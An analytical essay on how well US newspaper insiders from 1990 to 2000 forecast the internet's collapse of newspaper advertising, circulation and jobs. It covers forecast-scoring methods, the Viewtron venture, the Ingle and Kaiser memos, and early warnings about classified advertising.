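# How well newspaper insiders forecast the internet's damage to their own industry

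## How newspapers lost their income, and how to score a forecast of it

Between 2000 and 2022, US newspapers lost about four fifths of their advertising revenue as advertisers and readers moved to the internet. Insiders had been forecasting the effects of electronic media on the industry since about 1990. They included publishers, editors, trade bodies, the trade press, industry analysts, buyers of newspaper companies and others whose income came from newspapers or from advising on them. Their forecasts can now be compared with records of revenue, jobs and copies sold to see who was right, about what, and how early. The answer also bears on how much weight to give people in other kinds of knowledge work when they forecast what AI will do to their own jobs.

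### How a daily paper made its money

Daily newspapers sold copies to readers and sold those readers' attention to advertisers. In 2000, US newspapers took in $48.7 billion from advertising and $10.5 billion from circulation (subscriptions and single copies), according to the Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (Barthel, 2023). Advertising therefore made up about 82% of the two combined.

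Newspapers sold three kinds of advertising. Retail advertising, the display ads of local shops, brought in $21.4 billion in 2000. National advertising, from nationwide brands, brought in $7.7 billion. The remaining $19.6 billion came from classified advertising, small paid notices sorted by type, mainly for jobs, cars and homes. MediaPost's *Ad Spending in Newspapers Hit $48.7 Billion in 2000* (2001) reported these preliminary estimates from the Newspaper Association of America (NAA), the publishers' trade body.

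Classified was thus 40% of advertising in 2000. In the historical series that Raff gives in *Newspaper advertising expenditures*, it was only 18% in 1950, or $377 million out of $2,070 million. Its share of profit was probably higher than its share of sales. On the blog Newsosaur (2008), the industry commentator Alan Mutter estimated that classified had historically generated 40% of newspaper sales and more than 40% of profits. (The 40% fits advertising sales. If the base includes circulation revenue, the share in 2000 comes to about a third.)

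Most papers faced little local competition for any of this. A rival had to spend millions of dollars on a press and then absorb years of losses before it had enough readers to attract advertisers, according to Nieman Reports' *Newspapers Arrive at Economic Crossroads*. Classified ads gave the established paper an extra advantage, since people looking for a job or a flat chose the paper with the most ads, which in turn attracted more advertisers. Profits were high as a result. Publicly traded newspaper companies had an average operating margin (profit before tax as a share of revenue) of 19.5% in 1997, according to the media investment bank Veronis Suhler, later Veronis Suhler Stevenson or VSS. The average US manufacturer made 7.6%. Gannett, the chain that others measured themselves against, made 26.6%.

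A near-monopoly could also raise its prices almost at will, so its revenue was a poor guide to the health of the business. The same *Nieman Reports* article cites an estimate by the brokerage Sanford C. Bernstein that large metropolitan papers sold 8% less advertising space in 1991 than in 1980. Over the same period, the whole industry's advertising revenue doubled, from $14.8 billion to $30.3 billion, because papers raised their rates every year. Anyone who forecast from revenue alone was projecting the price increases forward as well as the demand.

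The internet removed the barriers that had kept rivals out of the newspaper business. Philip Meyer, a former Knight Ridder reporter who became a journalism professor, gave two reasons in *The Elite Newspaper of the Future* (2008). A website can add readers at no extra cost, whereas a newspaper pays for newsprint, ink and trucks in proportion to the copies it prints. Starting a website also costs next to nothing, so anyone with a computer could become a publisher. Classified advertising was the most exposed part of the business because people didn't need the news to use it. A searchable online list worked better than a printed one, and Craig Newmark's site, Craigslist, offered most listings free.

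### The revenue, circulation and job record

The table uses Barthel's figures, in dollars of the day.

| Year | Advertising revenue | Circulation revenue | Advertising as a share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | $48.7bn | $10.5bn | 82% |
| 2005 (peak) | $49.4bn | $10.7bn | 82% |
| 2009 | $27.6bn | $10.1bn | 73% |
| 2022 | $9.8bn | $11.6bn | 46% |

Newspapers' income from readers hardly changed in dollar terms, and almost the whole loss was in advertising. Revenue from classified ads fell from $19.6 billion in 2000 to roughly $6 billion in 2009, according to a calculation by Poynter (2010), the journalism institute's news site. That drop was nearly two thirds of the advertising revenue newspapers lost over those nine years.

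Newspaper advertising revenue fell 9% in 2001, then reached a new record four years later. This pattern was familiar to insiders. In Barthel's series, which begins in 1956, revenue fell in only five of the 44 years from 1957 to 2000, and each time it passed its old peak within five years. Such declines are cyclical, meaning that a recession causes them and the recovery reverses them, whereas a structural decline comes from a lasting change in the market and persists after the recovery. In 2005 the newspaper figures still looked cyclical.

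The NAA's 2000 figure, however, covered print only. The 2005 total included $2.0 billion of online advertising and $47.4 billion of print, according to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers*, so print advertising never regained its 2000 level. The total then fell 0.3% in 2006, 8% in 2007, 17% in 2008 and 27% in 2009. A deep recession in 2008 and 2009 again made it hard to tell how much of the drop would reverse, but almost none of it did.

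Weekday circulation fell more steadily, from 62.3 million copies in 1990 to 55.8 million in 2000 and 20.9 million in 2022. The 2022 figure omits some digital sales, because the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* do not fully report theirs to the industry's auditor. Barthel also gives a total that includes the digital subscription figures the two papers publish themselves, which is 43.0 million for 2022, up 12% on the year before. This total is rough because subscriptions and audited circulation follow different rules. It still suggests that a forecast for newspapers as a whole could be badly wrong for the two national titles and about right for most of the others.

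Newspaper jobs fell about as far as advertising. Fortune (2025) reported that the Medill School of Journalism at Northwestern University counted 365,460 newspaper jobs in 2005 and 91,550 in 2024. Medill's researchers found that no other industry in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey lost as many jobs over two decades, according to Nieman Lab. The Bureau has a separate series that also counts the self-employed and unpaid family members. That series appears in *Employment for Information* from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and puts newspaper employment at 490,600 in 1990, 395,600 in 2005, 89,800 in 2024 and 82,200 in 2025. Although the two counts differ in level, both fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2024.

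Newspapers are still closing. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from Medill's Local News Initiative, reports 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026, or nearly three a week. Twenty-six more counties lost their last local source of news, the largest one-year rise in at least five years, bringing the number of counties without one to 238. About 5,400 papers remain, mostly weeklies, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004.

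### Why 2011 has two different figures

The published figures for 2011 disagree, which makes it harder to check a forecast against this record. The NAA originally reported $20.7 billion from print advertising and $3.2 billion from online, a total of $23.9 billion. Chittum (2012), in *The NAA Newspaper Numbers*, reported this at the time as a 7% fall. Barthel's table gives $27.1 billion for the same year, which would be a 5% rise on 2010.

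The two 2011 figures probably differ because the definition changed. In April 2013 the NAA published a wider count of the industry's income, for which it had collected data on both 2011 and 2012. The release, which survives in PIworld's *NAA Releases Profile of American Newspaper Media Industry Revenue 2012* (2013), added $2.9 billion for 2012 from direct marketing, niche publications and non-daily papers. A note in Pew Research Center (2014) confirms that its 2012 advertising total includes that money. For 2011 the explanation is an inference, but it fits the numbers well, since the two figures differ by $3.1 billion and the companies in the NAA's sample reported that these categories shrank by 1% to 6% in 2012.

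So the apparent rise in 2011 comes from the change in definition, and every later figure uses the wider one. The NAA stopped publishing industry-wide revenue in 2014 (Pew Research Center, *Newspapers*, 2016). Since then Pew has estimated the totals from the yearly percentage changes at publicly traded newspaper companies, of which only four remained by 2022. Under the NAA's old definition, the $9.8 billion for 2022 would be closer to $8.6 billion.

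The choice of definition affects scoring. A prediction made in 2000 that newspaper advertising would halve would have come true in 2011 on the old definition and in 2013 on the wider one. The fair rule is to score a forecast by the definition in use when it was written, so a 2010 forecast of 2011 is compared with $23.9 billion.

The NAA, which compiled the industry's revenue figures, was itself an insider with an interest in what they showed. By 2012 its quarterly figures had fallen for 26 quarters in a row. Its chief executive, Caroline Little, told an interviewer that each release produced about 100 news stories declaring the industry dead, and in 2013 the association stopped publishing quarterly figures. Poynter (2013) reported that the NAA's first attempt at a broader count included $5.5 billion of revenue that it had not counted before. Little said the aim was better information about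 a changing business, which may well be true, since the new categories were real income. But the wider count also made the total look better just as the old one was at its worst, and forecasts of "newspaper revenue" from before and after 2013 do not refer to quite the same thing.

### How to score a forecast without probabilities

The most demanding test of a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. If someone calls ten events 70% likely, about seven of them should happen. If only four do, the forecaster was overconfident. Measuring calibration requires many probability forecasts, and newspaper insiders rarely gave any. They mostly made point forecasts, which give a single number or date with no range or probability, so nobody can tell whether the forecaster was nearly certain or guessing.

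Cruder measures still work. For example, suppose a hypothetical newspaper earned $100 million from advertising last year. Three analysts forecast $84 million, $96 million and $105 million for this year, and the newspaper then earns $90 million.

Bias is the average signed error, forecast minus result. The errors here are −6, +6 and +15, so the bias is +5, meaning the forecasts were $5 million too high on average. Average absolute error ignores the signs and measures how far off the forecasts were. The misses of 6, 6 and 15 average $9 million. Large errors can cancel out in the bias, so two analysts who miss by +30 and −30 have zero bias but an average absolute error of $30 million.

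Another check is whether the range of forecasts contained the result. Here the range ran from $84 million to $105 million and did contain it, but without the most pessimistic analyst's forecast it would have started at $96 million and would not have. The range is a weak substitute for a confidence interval, because nobody in the group claimed that the result would fall between the highest and lowest forecasts. But if the result falls outside the range, the whole group probably shared a mistaken assumption.

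Finally, a forecast should beat a naive forecast, which needs no expertise. The simplest naive forecast is that this year will be like last year, which gives $100 million and misses by $10 million. The analysts missed by $9 million on average, so their expertise reduced the error by only $1 million.

Repeating last year's number was a hard benchmark to beat from 2001 to 2006, when US newspaper advertising rose or fell by an average of 3.6% a year, so the forecast would have been off by about that much. It was easy to beat from 2007 to 2009, when advertising fell by an average of 17% a year and an insider could have done better merely by expecting some decline. A second naive rule, "the same change as last year", is therefore also worth testing. It would have forecast falls in both 2008 and 2009 but underestimated each by around 10 percentage points.

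### Direction, size and timing

A forecast can be right about direction and size but wrong about timing, and a single overall verdict hides this. If the imagined forecaster of 2000 had predicted that advertising revenue would halve within five years, the prediction would have looked absurd in 2005, when revenue was at a record. Revenue did halve, but six or eight years late, depending on the definition. The forecast would have helped a publisher decide whether to buy a press meant to run for decades, but not whether to sell the company in 2001 or 2005.

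A forecast can also get the direction and timing right but the size wrong. Suppose someone had said in 2006 that revenue would start falling by 3% a year. They would have had the turning point right almost to the month, but their forecast implied a fall of about 9% by 2009, and the actual fall was 44%. Scored only on direction, the forecast would get full marks, even though a company that borrowed money relying on it could have gone bankrupt.

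Meyer predicted the right direction, but he expected the change to come too slowly and missed one of its main mechanisms. In 2008 he wrote that his 1995 article on lower profits had predicted the financial turbulence the industry was then in. He also conceded that his later book, *The Vanishing Newspaper*, had underestimated how fast the internet would act, and he was "ashamed to admit" that it never mentioned Craig Newmark.

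Some forecasts are too vague to score. In the Local News Initiative's 2026 article, Dick Tofel, a consultant and former Dow Jones executive, says that a recession would bring "an enormous number of failures very soon thereafter", and that without one the slow decline will continue. This may be a sound judgment, and it sensibly separates cyclical losses from structural ones. But it gives no number for "enormous" and no date for "soon", so if a recession comes, people could argue either way about whether he was right. Many older insider statements have the same defect, and usually only their direction can be checked.

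### Hindsight selection

None of these measures corrects for hindsight selection. People remember the forecasts that came true and forget the rest, which makes foresight look more common than it was.

Chance alone can produce an impressive forecasting record. If 64 publishers each tossed a coin every January to predict whether revenue would rise or fall, on average one of them would be right six years running. A journalist who later looked for a publisher with a good record would find that one, print the six correct calls, and never hear about the other 63. Real forecasters do better than coins at least some of the time, but the journalist's method would find an apparently skilled forecaster even if they didn't. Similarly, someone who collects foolish quotations will find plenty in any industry, but they are weak evidence of what the typical publisher believed.

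The partial remedy is to choose forecasts by who made them and when, before looking at how they turned out. A single farsighted memo proves that somebody could see the danger that year with the information then available, but we can't learn from it how many colleagues saw the same thing, or how many equally confident memos were wrong and thrown away. Regular series are better evidence for that. VSS, for instance, published a five-year forecast every year, so its wrong forecasts stayed in print along with its accurate ones.

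## Two early internal memos: Knight Ridder in 1990 and the Washington Post in 1992

People who argue that newspaper insiders saw the internet coming often cite two memos. Robert Ingle, executive editor of the *San Jose Mercury News*, wrote one in January 1990 for Knight Ridder, the chain that owned his paper. Robert Kaiser, managing editor of the *Washington Post*, wrote the other in August 1992. Both wrote after the failure of Viewtron, an electronic news service that Knight Ridder had closed in 1986 after spending about $50 million on it. Other newspaper companies had noticed the failure.

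### Viewtron

In January 1979 James Batten, a Knight Ridder executive, called the newspaper designer Roger Fidler to Miami and told him about a secret project. Fidler described it in *Roger Fidler*, a 2013 interview for Riptide, an oral history of digital journalism run by Harvard's Shorenstein Center. Batten sent him and three colleagues to England to study Prestel, a service that used the telephone line to put pages of text on a home television, a technology called videotex. Knight Ridder and the phone company AT&T built an American version, tested it in Coral Gables, near Miami, and launched it commercially in October 1983.

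Customers needed a special terminal costing $600 to $900 and paid $12 a month plus $1 an hour for the phone line, according to Howard Finberg's account for Poynter (2003). They could read the *Miami Herald* the night before delivery, look up flight times, check a bank balance, order a meal and send messages to other subscribers. Most of this was cheaper or easier to get elsewhere, often from a newspaper. Knight Ridder had projected that 5,000 homes would subscribe. By 1984 it had spent $35 million and had fewer than 3,000 subscribers, according to *The Newspaper That Almost Seized the Future* (2011), Michael Shapiro's history of the *Mercury News* in the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

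In 1985 Knight Ridder was selling software that let people connect to Viewtron from an ordinary personal computer. Over the service's last six months, subscribers rose from about 3,000 to more than 20,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). The timing suggests that the price of the terminal had kept people away, but it doesn't show that the service could ever have covered its costs. Knight Ridder shut it in March 1986 and laid off 139 people.

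Batten, by then the company's president, concluded that videotex was "not likely to be a threat to either newspaper advertising or readership" for the foreseeable future. He was right about videotex, which disappeared, and newspaper advertising was still setting records in 2000. But Fidler recalled that the closure of Viewtron and a similar service at Times Mirror left many executives thinking that electronic news would not happen any time soon. In Riptide's *The Teletext/Videotex Era*, a Time Inc. executive whose service had failed remembered that "print felt pretty good" afterwards.

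Viewtron's usage records supported a different lesson. Fidler said that email, chat, auctions and games drove use of the service, and that news did not rank first. Yet customers told interviewers that they really wanted news. Knight Ridder had good evidence in the early 1980s that people would go online mainly to deal with one another, but its managers were thinking mostly about costs when they closed the service.

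Insiders also sometimes overestimated electronic media, as the forecasts for videotex show. *Business Week* reported in June 1981 that hundreds of companies were confident videotex would be big business by 1990, according to the *American Journalism Review* (AJR). Those companies lost at least $100 million. The consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton predicted that electronic retailing would be worth $50 billion to $60 billion a year by the mid-1990s. It reached $70 billion in about 2003, so they were roughly right about its size but most of a decade early. Before Viewtron opened, Easton (1980), in *Viewdata*, was already sceptical and compared the technology with AT&T's Picturephone, a $200 million flop. The newspaper companies' excessive optimism in 1981 helped make them too relaxed in 1986.

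### Ingle's memo and Mercury Center

In late 1989 Knight Ridder put Ingle on a task force on the chain's future. He hated it, and later complained that members sat around trying to forecast the price of newsprint in ten years. So he wrote his own report. He typed it at night in his breakfast nook on an Apple II, according to a 2007 *Business Week* story retold by the Canadian Journalism Foundation, and sent it to Tony Ridder, who ran the newspaper division.

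Ingle expected personal computers and modems to become ubiquitous. He also expected flat screens, portable devices and software that would manage information for its user. He thought people would form "communities of interest" online with others who lived far away. He wrote that newspapers still dominated advertising for jobs, homes and cars but would lose that advantage. All of this came true, but it is hard to score as a forecast because Ingle gave no dates or amounts and did not say what kind of competitor would take the advertising. Only 13% of homes in the county around San Jose had a computer and modem at the time, so these changes could have come ten years earlier or later and still matched his predictions.

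His recommendation was more precise. He wanted a cheap laboratory that would offer readers many small electronic services and keep the ones they used. He thought Viewtron had been wrong to impose one large innovation on people who weren't ready for it. He also insisted that the laboratory sit inside the newsroom, since a separate enterprise would be "crippling if not fatal". He wanted to extend the life of the printed newspaper, not replace it.

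Ridder asked for a business plan, which took Ingle a year and a half. Mercury Center opened in 1993 on America Online (AOL), the dial-up service, when only about a dozen newspapers had anything similar. It cost $9.95 a month. By early 1994 about 5,000 new AOL subscribers had signed up for it, less than 2% of the paper's readers. In January 1995 Mercury Center became the first US news site to move to the web, and by late May it had 2,700 web subscribers. Its revenue that month was $120,000, including $19,000 from electronic classifieds. The newspaper was taking in about $250 million a year, so the site added roughly 0.6% to the paper's monthly revenue.

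Ingle didn't get the newsroom laboratory he had asked for. The sales staff saw Mercury Center as an intrusion, and reporters reminded its editors that there was a newspaper to put out. Someone in the newsroom called it "Bob Ingle's new train set". In December 1996 Mercury Center moved to separate offices downtown. Early results showed that users cared less about the day's stories than about two extras that cost more, the archive of old articles and NewsHound, which searched for new articles on subjects they chose. In 1998 the paper dropped its access fee to attract more traffic and advertising, an approach closer to the old newspaper business than to the experiment's findings.

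### What Knight Ridder paid for and what it turned down

Knight Ridder spent a good deal on digital projects after Ingle's memo. It paid for Mercury Center, websites at its other papers and, from 1992, a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, where Fidler designed a newspaper for a tablet computer that did not yet exist. Later it bought the jobs site CareerBuilder with the Tribune Company. In 2000 its digital operations lost $46 million, nearly as much as Viewtron had cost in total.

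Knight Ridder also turned down a stake in eBay, which Jeff Skoll, the startup's second employee, offered it in 1996. Ingle told Shapiro that he had wanted to buy control, and that Ridder declined because he didn't see how online auctions fitted with classified advertising. Mary Jean Connors, the head of human resources, did not dispute this, but said the company "looked at a million things" and nobody could say which would succeed. Her defence is reasonable, because most of the other startups Knight Ridder rejected presumably failed, though nobody has published a list of them.

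The Boulder laboratory is harder to judge, because the two people most involved disagree about why it closed. It never cost more than $1 million a year. Fidler said that Ridder, who took over as chief executive in 1995, saw no value in long-range research and wanted quick profits. In Riptide's *Tony Ridder*, also from 2013, Ridder said he liked the tablet idea and offered to move the staff to San Jose, but that Fidler refused to work for Ingle, which Fidler confirms. Both men were recalling events from 18 years earlier in which their reputations were at stake, and Ridder got at least one date wrong. He placed the committee that led to Mercury Center in about 1992, more than two years after Ingle's memo.

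Ridder knew that classified advertising was in danger. When his editors asked him in about 1995 what kept him awake at night, he answered "electronic classified". In the interview he said he had told his publishers to build the best internet business they could, even at the expense of print. They replied that he was also pressing them for profits, and that print earned more. He now thinks no decision could have saved the company, which he sold in 2006. But the interviewers had suggested that conclusion by asking him whether newspaper executives were like swimmers facing an overwhelming tide.

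### Kaiser's memo, claim by claim

Kaiser wrote his memo after a conference in Japan on the future of "multimedia", to which Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, had invited him. Mark Potts, a co-founder of the Post's website, wrote in The Media Online that Kaiser drafted the seven-page memo in longhand on the flight home. The memo went to Donald Graham, the Post's publisher, and other senior executives. Ihle (2025) reprinted nearly all of it on a blog of the German newspaper *taz*.

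The memo's computing forecast came from Dave Nagel, the head of Apple's Advanced Technology Group, who predicted that by the end of the decade fairly cheap personal computers would hold a billion bits of memory, carry out a billion instructions a second and exchange data at a billion bits a second. Kaiser asked other experts at the conference whether this was too optimistic, and none thought so. Two of the three numbers were right. A billion bits is about 125 megabytes, an ordinary amount of memory for a new computer in 2000, and new processors passed a billion instructions a second around then. The third number was wrong for home connections, which were the ones that mattered to newspapers. Some office machines could exchange data at a billion bits a second by 2000, but most American homes with internet access still dialled in at 56,000 bits a second or less. Kaiser did warn that someone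 would have to build the fibre network first.

Kaiser was wrong about customised news. The computer people at the conference assumed that the public would love to assemble individual newspapers, but he thought most people would rather listen to a storyteller. He may have been right that few readers want to do an editor's work. But he considered only news chosen by the reader or by an editor, and software later chose it based on what each reader clicked on. Donald Graham was first on the memo's distribution list and by 2013 was also a director of Facebook. In Riptide's *Donald Graham*, he called it a "big mistake" that the Post's website still showed every visitor the same page that year.

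The memo's best prediction was its description of electronic classifieds, which was accurate and came three years before Craigslist began. Kaiser asked whether someone buying a car for a college student would rather read the Post's current listings or see every small car with under 60,000 miles priced between $5,000 and $7,000. He urged the company to design such a service at once, but his plan for making money from it was wrong. He wanted the Post to tell would-be competitors about the project but "reserve the right to postpone implementation" until a launch would earn more money or deter a rival. The plan depended on the Post controlling the timing and on electronic ads selling for something like the old prices. Ridder estimated in 2013 that filling a job through CareerBuilder cost an employer perhaps 15% of what a print ad had. At that rate, a newspaper could have won the whole online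 market and still lost most of its revenue from job ads.

Kaiser's prediction about the role of editors was too vague to score. He suspected that in the 21st century even people comfortable with computers would want reporters and editors to sort through the glut of information for them. Millions of people do pay for that and many more do without it, but he didn't predict how many would want it. His related claim that the Post's readers "like the package much more than any of its elements" is easier to test. If so, the preference did not last, since readers took the comics, box scores and car ads separately once each was available online.

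Fidler made the same mistake. In a 1994 video he said that people thought of their newspaper as a friend and cared where their information came from. Kennedy points out in *Roger Fidler predicted the future of news delivery* that most news proved so generic that few people would pay for a particular version. Kaiser and Fidler had both spent their careers at newspapers, so they had a personal stake in believing that a newspaper's judgement would stay valuable.

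The memo contains several other forecasts that admirers rarely mention.

| Forecast | Who made it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Films on demand could decimate the movie rental business | Speakers at the conference | Right, but undated. The rental chain Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010 |
| The television sets of 2000 would be Apples and IBMs | Nicholas Negroponte, MIT Media Lab | Wrong |
| Newspapers could drive the TV networks out of news | George Gilder, technology writer | Wrong |
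| The Post could sell an electronic edition for several times the newsstand price, with real money perhaps ten years out | Kaiser | Wrong. The Post's website was still free in 2002 |
| Newspapers would survive | Everyone Kaiser asked | Too vague, because nobody gave a date or a size |

Kaiser also missed a great deal. A critic at the technology site GigaOm argued in *The one big thing that newspaper visionaries didn't foresee* (2012) that the largest omission was social media. Kaiser also missed search engines, though he came close. He asked people at the conference what they would like to do in the electronic future, and many wanted to find all the journalism on subjects that interested them. He took this as a vote for edited information, "what we can provide". But a search engine could also meet that demand, using articles from any newspaper, with no special need for the Post. Ihle credits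 the memo with foreseeing search engines, but Kaiser proposed only a better way to search the Post's own articles, so that customers would pay the Post as well as, or instead of, the database company Nexis.

### What the Post did next

The Post pursued several of Kaiser's ideas, though Ihle jokes that if it had pursued half of them, it might have bought Amazon, whose founder, Jeff Bezos, bought the paper in 2013. Graham and his deputy, Alan Spoon, agreed to treat the new medium as an opportunity. Graham put Spoon in charge of it outside the newspaper, because he thought a digital manager would get nowhere as one more person at the publisher's weekly meeting. Ingle had advised the opposite. After failing to agree terms with AOL, the Post opened a paid service on Interchange, AT&T's online network. Graham remembered it having about 30,000 subscribers in "1994 or whatever it was", several times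 as many as Mercury Center had.

The Post also moved early on online job ads. When a joint venture with other newspaper companies stalled, it hired the startup Junglee to build its own system, which Graham said put the Post three years ahead of other papers. The Post still led Washington's online help-wanted market in 2013, though Graham said the market was small.

The Post ignored other parts of the memo. Kaiser had pictured the electronic Post "not as a newspaper on a screen" but as something like a computer game with a serious purpose. Graham estimated that the website was 99% newspaper articles in 1995. Dan Froomkin, who joined it in 1997, recalled in CJR (2013) that the site ran neck and neck with the *New York Times* in online readership for a while. At headquarters, meanwhile, the big news was the purchase of new printing presses.

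The most repeated story about the Post dates from 1998. Kaiser's 2014 essay for the Brookings Institution, *The Bad News About the News*, describes how Ralph Terkowitz, a Post vice president, visited Sergey Brin and Larry Page in the garage where they were working on what became Google. They were looking for backers, but the Post did not invest. "We kicked it around," Terkowitz said. He had received Kaiser's memo six years earlier.

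Kaiser's memo does not show that the Post ignored a warning, because it did not cover search as a business, and Graham and his colleagues were looking at many startups in those years. Some of their investments paid off, and Graham put the after-tax profit on early investments in mobile phone networks at more than $200 million. He attributed the Post's failure to never hiring the kind of engineers who were building AOL, which he called "one of our central failures". Kaiser had proposed using "consultants and our own talent" for both of his projects, with one or two people a night converting the paper into electronic form.

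### How much the memos prove

The heads of both companies received these memos years before the damage. The public learned of them only afterwards, when a memo predicting little change would not have been news, so both may have been selected in hindsight. *Business Week* reported on Ingle's memo in November 2007, when newspaper advertising was in its second year of decline. Potts released Kaiser's memo in August 2012, and Anderson (2012) noted in *Newspapers and digital* that many of the predictions Kaiser had heard in Japan had come true.

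The archives have the same problem. Riptide's *Documents* lists memos and proposals by other insiders, including a 1986 plea for a computer department in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom and a series of 1994 proposals by Walter Isaacson for an electronic network at Time Inc. Hardly anyone remembers these. But the project mostly interviewed people who had worked on digital media, and the collection holds papers they chose to hand over. Some early believers left no famous memo. A journalist who worked on StarText, a newspaper online service of the early 1980s, wrote in *The Story of StarText* (2009) that "some of us did see it coming".

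Other forecasts by people at the same companies are a better test, and they were often wrong. In 1995 Barry Parr, Mercury Center's marketing director, passed on an advertiser's suggestion to make the site free. The paper's leaders answered that giving the content away would turn the *Mercury News* into a $25 million business. The site went free in 1998, and in 2006 the paper's revenue was still about $235 million, down $106 million from 2000. The leaders had worried that readers would stop paying, but $100 million of the loss came from employers, whose job advertising fell 85%, from $118 million to $18 million. Kathy Yates, the general manager, had come closer to foreseeing this during the 1991 recession, when job ads dropped 10% and she asked herself what would happen if they dropped 25%. The question seemed academic once the ads recovered.

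Ingle's later record is also mixed. By 1997 he expected Microsoft's Sidewalk city guides to take the local market from newspapers, but Microsoft sold Sidewalk in 1999. Craigslist had been running in San Francisco, about an hour from Ingle's old newsroom, since 1995.

Fidler's forecasts show how selective quotation can make one person's record look better than it was. In 1981 he wrote that people would read newspapers on thin, one-pound touch screens by 2000 or soon after. The editor of Viewtron called this a "nutball idea". In October 1993 he planned to start selling a tablet within two years and expected electronic newspapers to compete fully with print by about 2010, according to a forecast collected by Elon University. Ridder remembered him saying in about 1994 that suitable screens would be common in five years. In his 1997 book Fidler imagined tablets becoming popular by September 2010.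 Apple released the iPad in April 2010, and people now quote his 2010 date. That forecast was excellent, but he had also given earlier dates, and anyone who had invested based on those would have lost money.

The nearest thing to an unselected sample of forecasts may be a 1993 discussion titled "Are Newspapers Dead?" on JForum, an online board for journalists. Participants posted over several weeks, and the transcript includes both good and bad guesses. GeekWire (2013) found some of the predictions wildly off, and its writer admitted having forecast in 1992 that online news would bring a renaissance of original reporting. *The future of news, as predicted in 1993* (Renaud, 2013) quotes another passage predicting that AT&T, the television networks, the film studios and the government would fight over control of information, which would slow the death of newspapers. Renaud notes that these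 pundits did not foresee Craigslist. Like Ingle, they were watching for a rival at least as large as a newspaper company.

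## Warnings about classified advertising, 1996 to 2000

Ingle and Kaiser had warned their own companies in private memos that newspapers could lose their classified ads to computers. By 1996 the industry's trade body was giving the same warning in public, with figures. Back in 1980, the media researcher Benjamin Compaine had written that classified advertising suited electronic delivery and that newspapers might have to "take the lead" before somebody else did (quoted in Herndon's 2010 doctoral thesis, *The U.S. newspaper industry’s relationship with online media 1980-2005*).

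### Why a database beats a printed column

*Setting Standards For Classified Ads* (Watt, 1998), a report from an industry conference, contrasted printed classified ads, which people read by running down a column, with online ads, which they search to see only those that match what they want. The difference matters most when a reader has several requirements. A nurse who wanted night shifts at a hospital near home had to read every nursing ad in the paper, and many didn't mention the shift, because employers paid for space and kept their ads short. Online listings had room for salary levels, facts about the industry and career advice, according to a study by the research firm Forrester covered in The Media Leader's *Internet Brings Huge Changes In Traditional Media Consumption*.

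The Newspaper Association of America (NAA) set up a task force to agree on standard fields for job, car and property ads, since a computer can sort cars by price only if every ad gives the price in the same field. The NAA's president, John Sturm, said the value of online classifieds would depend on "both the depth of the data and the power of the database", according to Cover Pages' *NAA Task Force to Develop Standards for Online Classified Ads*.

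Search also threatened to shift the advantage of carrying the most ads from the established local paper to the biggest database in the country. In *The Price of Information Has Fallen and It Can't Get Up* (1997), the technology writer Clay Shirky observed that people might drive three miles for used baby clothes, thirty for a used car and sixty for rare coins, so a single national database in which each buyer set the distance would serve them all best. He added that it would "destroy a huge source of newspapers revenue".

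Car buyers were already changing their habits. Carlson (1999), in *Nibbling on Newspapers' Bread and Butter*, described a 69-year-old former journalism dean who read at least two newspapers a day and bought a new car without looking at a newspaper ad. In August 1999 the market research firm J.D. Power reported that 40% of new-vehicle buyers used the internet at some point in the process.

### Why profit fell faster than revenue

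A hypothetical newspaper has revenue of $100 million, including $32 million from classified ads, and costs of $80 million, leaving a profit of $20 million. If it loses a quarter of its classified advertising, revenue falls by $8 million. Printing fewer pages and paying less commission saves perhaps $2 million, but the paper needs the same presses, trucks and reporters as before. Revenue therefore falls 8%, while profit falls 30%, to $14 million. Losing half the classified advertising would cut revenue by 16% and profit by 60%.

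Evans and Wurster, two consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, put this problem into a general theory in *Strategy and the New Economics of Information*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1997. They argued that companies had always had to choose between telling a few people a lot and telling many people a little, and that electronic networks were removing the need to choose. Networks were also separating information from the physical things that carried it. Many businesses held together only because the two had been inseparable, and once the two were separated, each part of the business would face its own competitors. Delivery fleets and other costly equipment, which had kept rivals out, could become a burden that new entrants didn't share.

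Newspapers fitted the theory closely, since they sold news, display advertising and classified listings together mainly because all three came off the same press. In *Blown to Bits*, their book of 2000, Evans and Wurster estimated that classified brought in about 40% of a newspaper's revenue and accounted for only 10% of its costs. They concluded that most newspapers could not survive financially without it. The arithmetic is easy to follow with the imaginary paper. On their percentages it would earn $40 million from classified and spend $8 million on it, leaving a surplus of $32 million. Since the whole paper makes only $20 million, everything else in it must lose $12 million. (The 10% can only be the extra cost of adding classified ads to a newspaper that already exists. Anyone printing the ads alone would have had to pay for a press.)

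Evans and Wurster were right about how newspapers would lose classified advertising, but they did not say when. A publisher reading them in 1997 or 2000 could not have learned whether it would happen in three years or thirty.

### The forecasts

In a 1996 speech at Connections, the industry's new media conference, the NAA's vice president of classifieds, Tony Marsella, warned that newspapers could lose a substantial part of their classified business within five years if they did not deal with online competition. He thought job ads were the most vulnerable. He said profit margins would be 9% if newspapers lost a quarter of their classified ads and 3% if they lost half. Outing (1996) reported the speech in a column for the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher*.

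Outing took these to be the margins on classified advertising. Herndon, citing the NAA's magazine *Presstime*, describes them as the operating margins of a whole newspaper whose margin starts at 14%, which makes more sense. The three margins fit a paper that gets a third of its revenue from classified advertising and saves about 30 cents in costs for every dollar of advertising it loses. So the NAA had worked out the effect on profits correctly. Marsella did not say how likely either case was, and he made both depend on newspapers failing to respond, so a publisher could accept the arithmetic and still expect to avoid the loss.

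The same research showed that newspapers had already lost much of the market to other print media. Employers were spending about 80% of their recruitment budgets outside newspapers, and about 58% of spending on property classifieds went elsewhere. Free apartment guides were taking in $1 billion a year. The association's economist said that "the entire classified category should be considered at risk".

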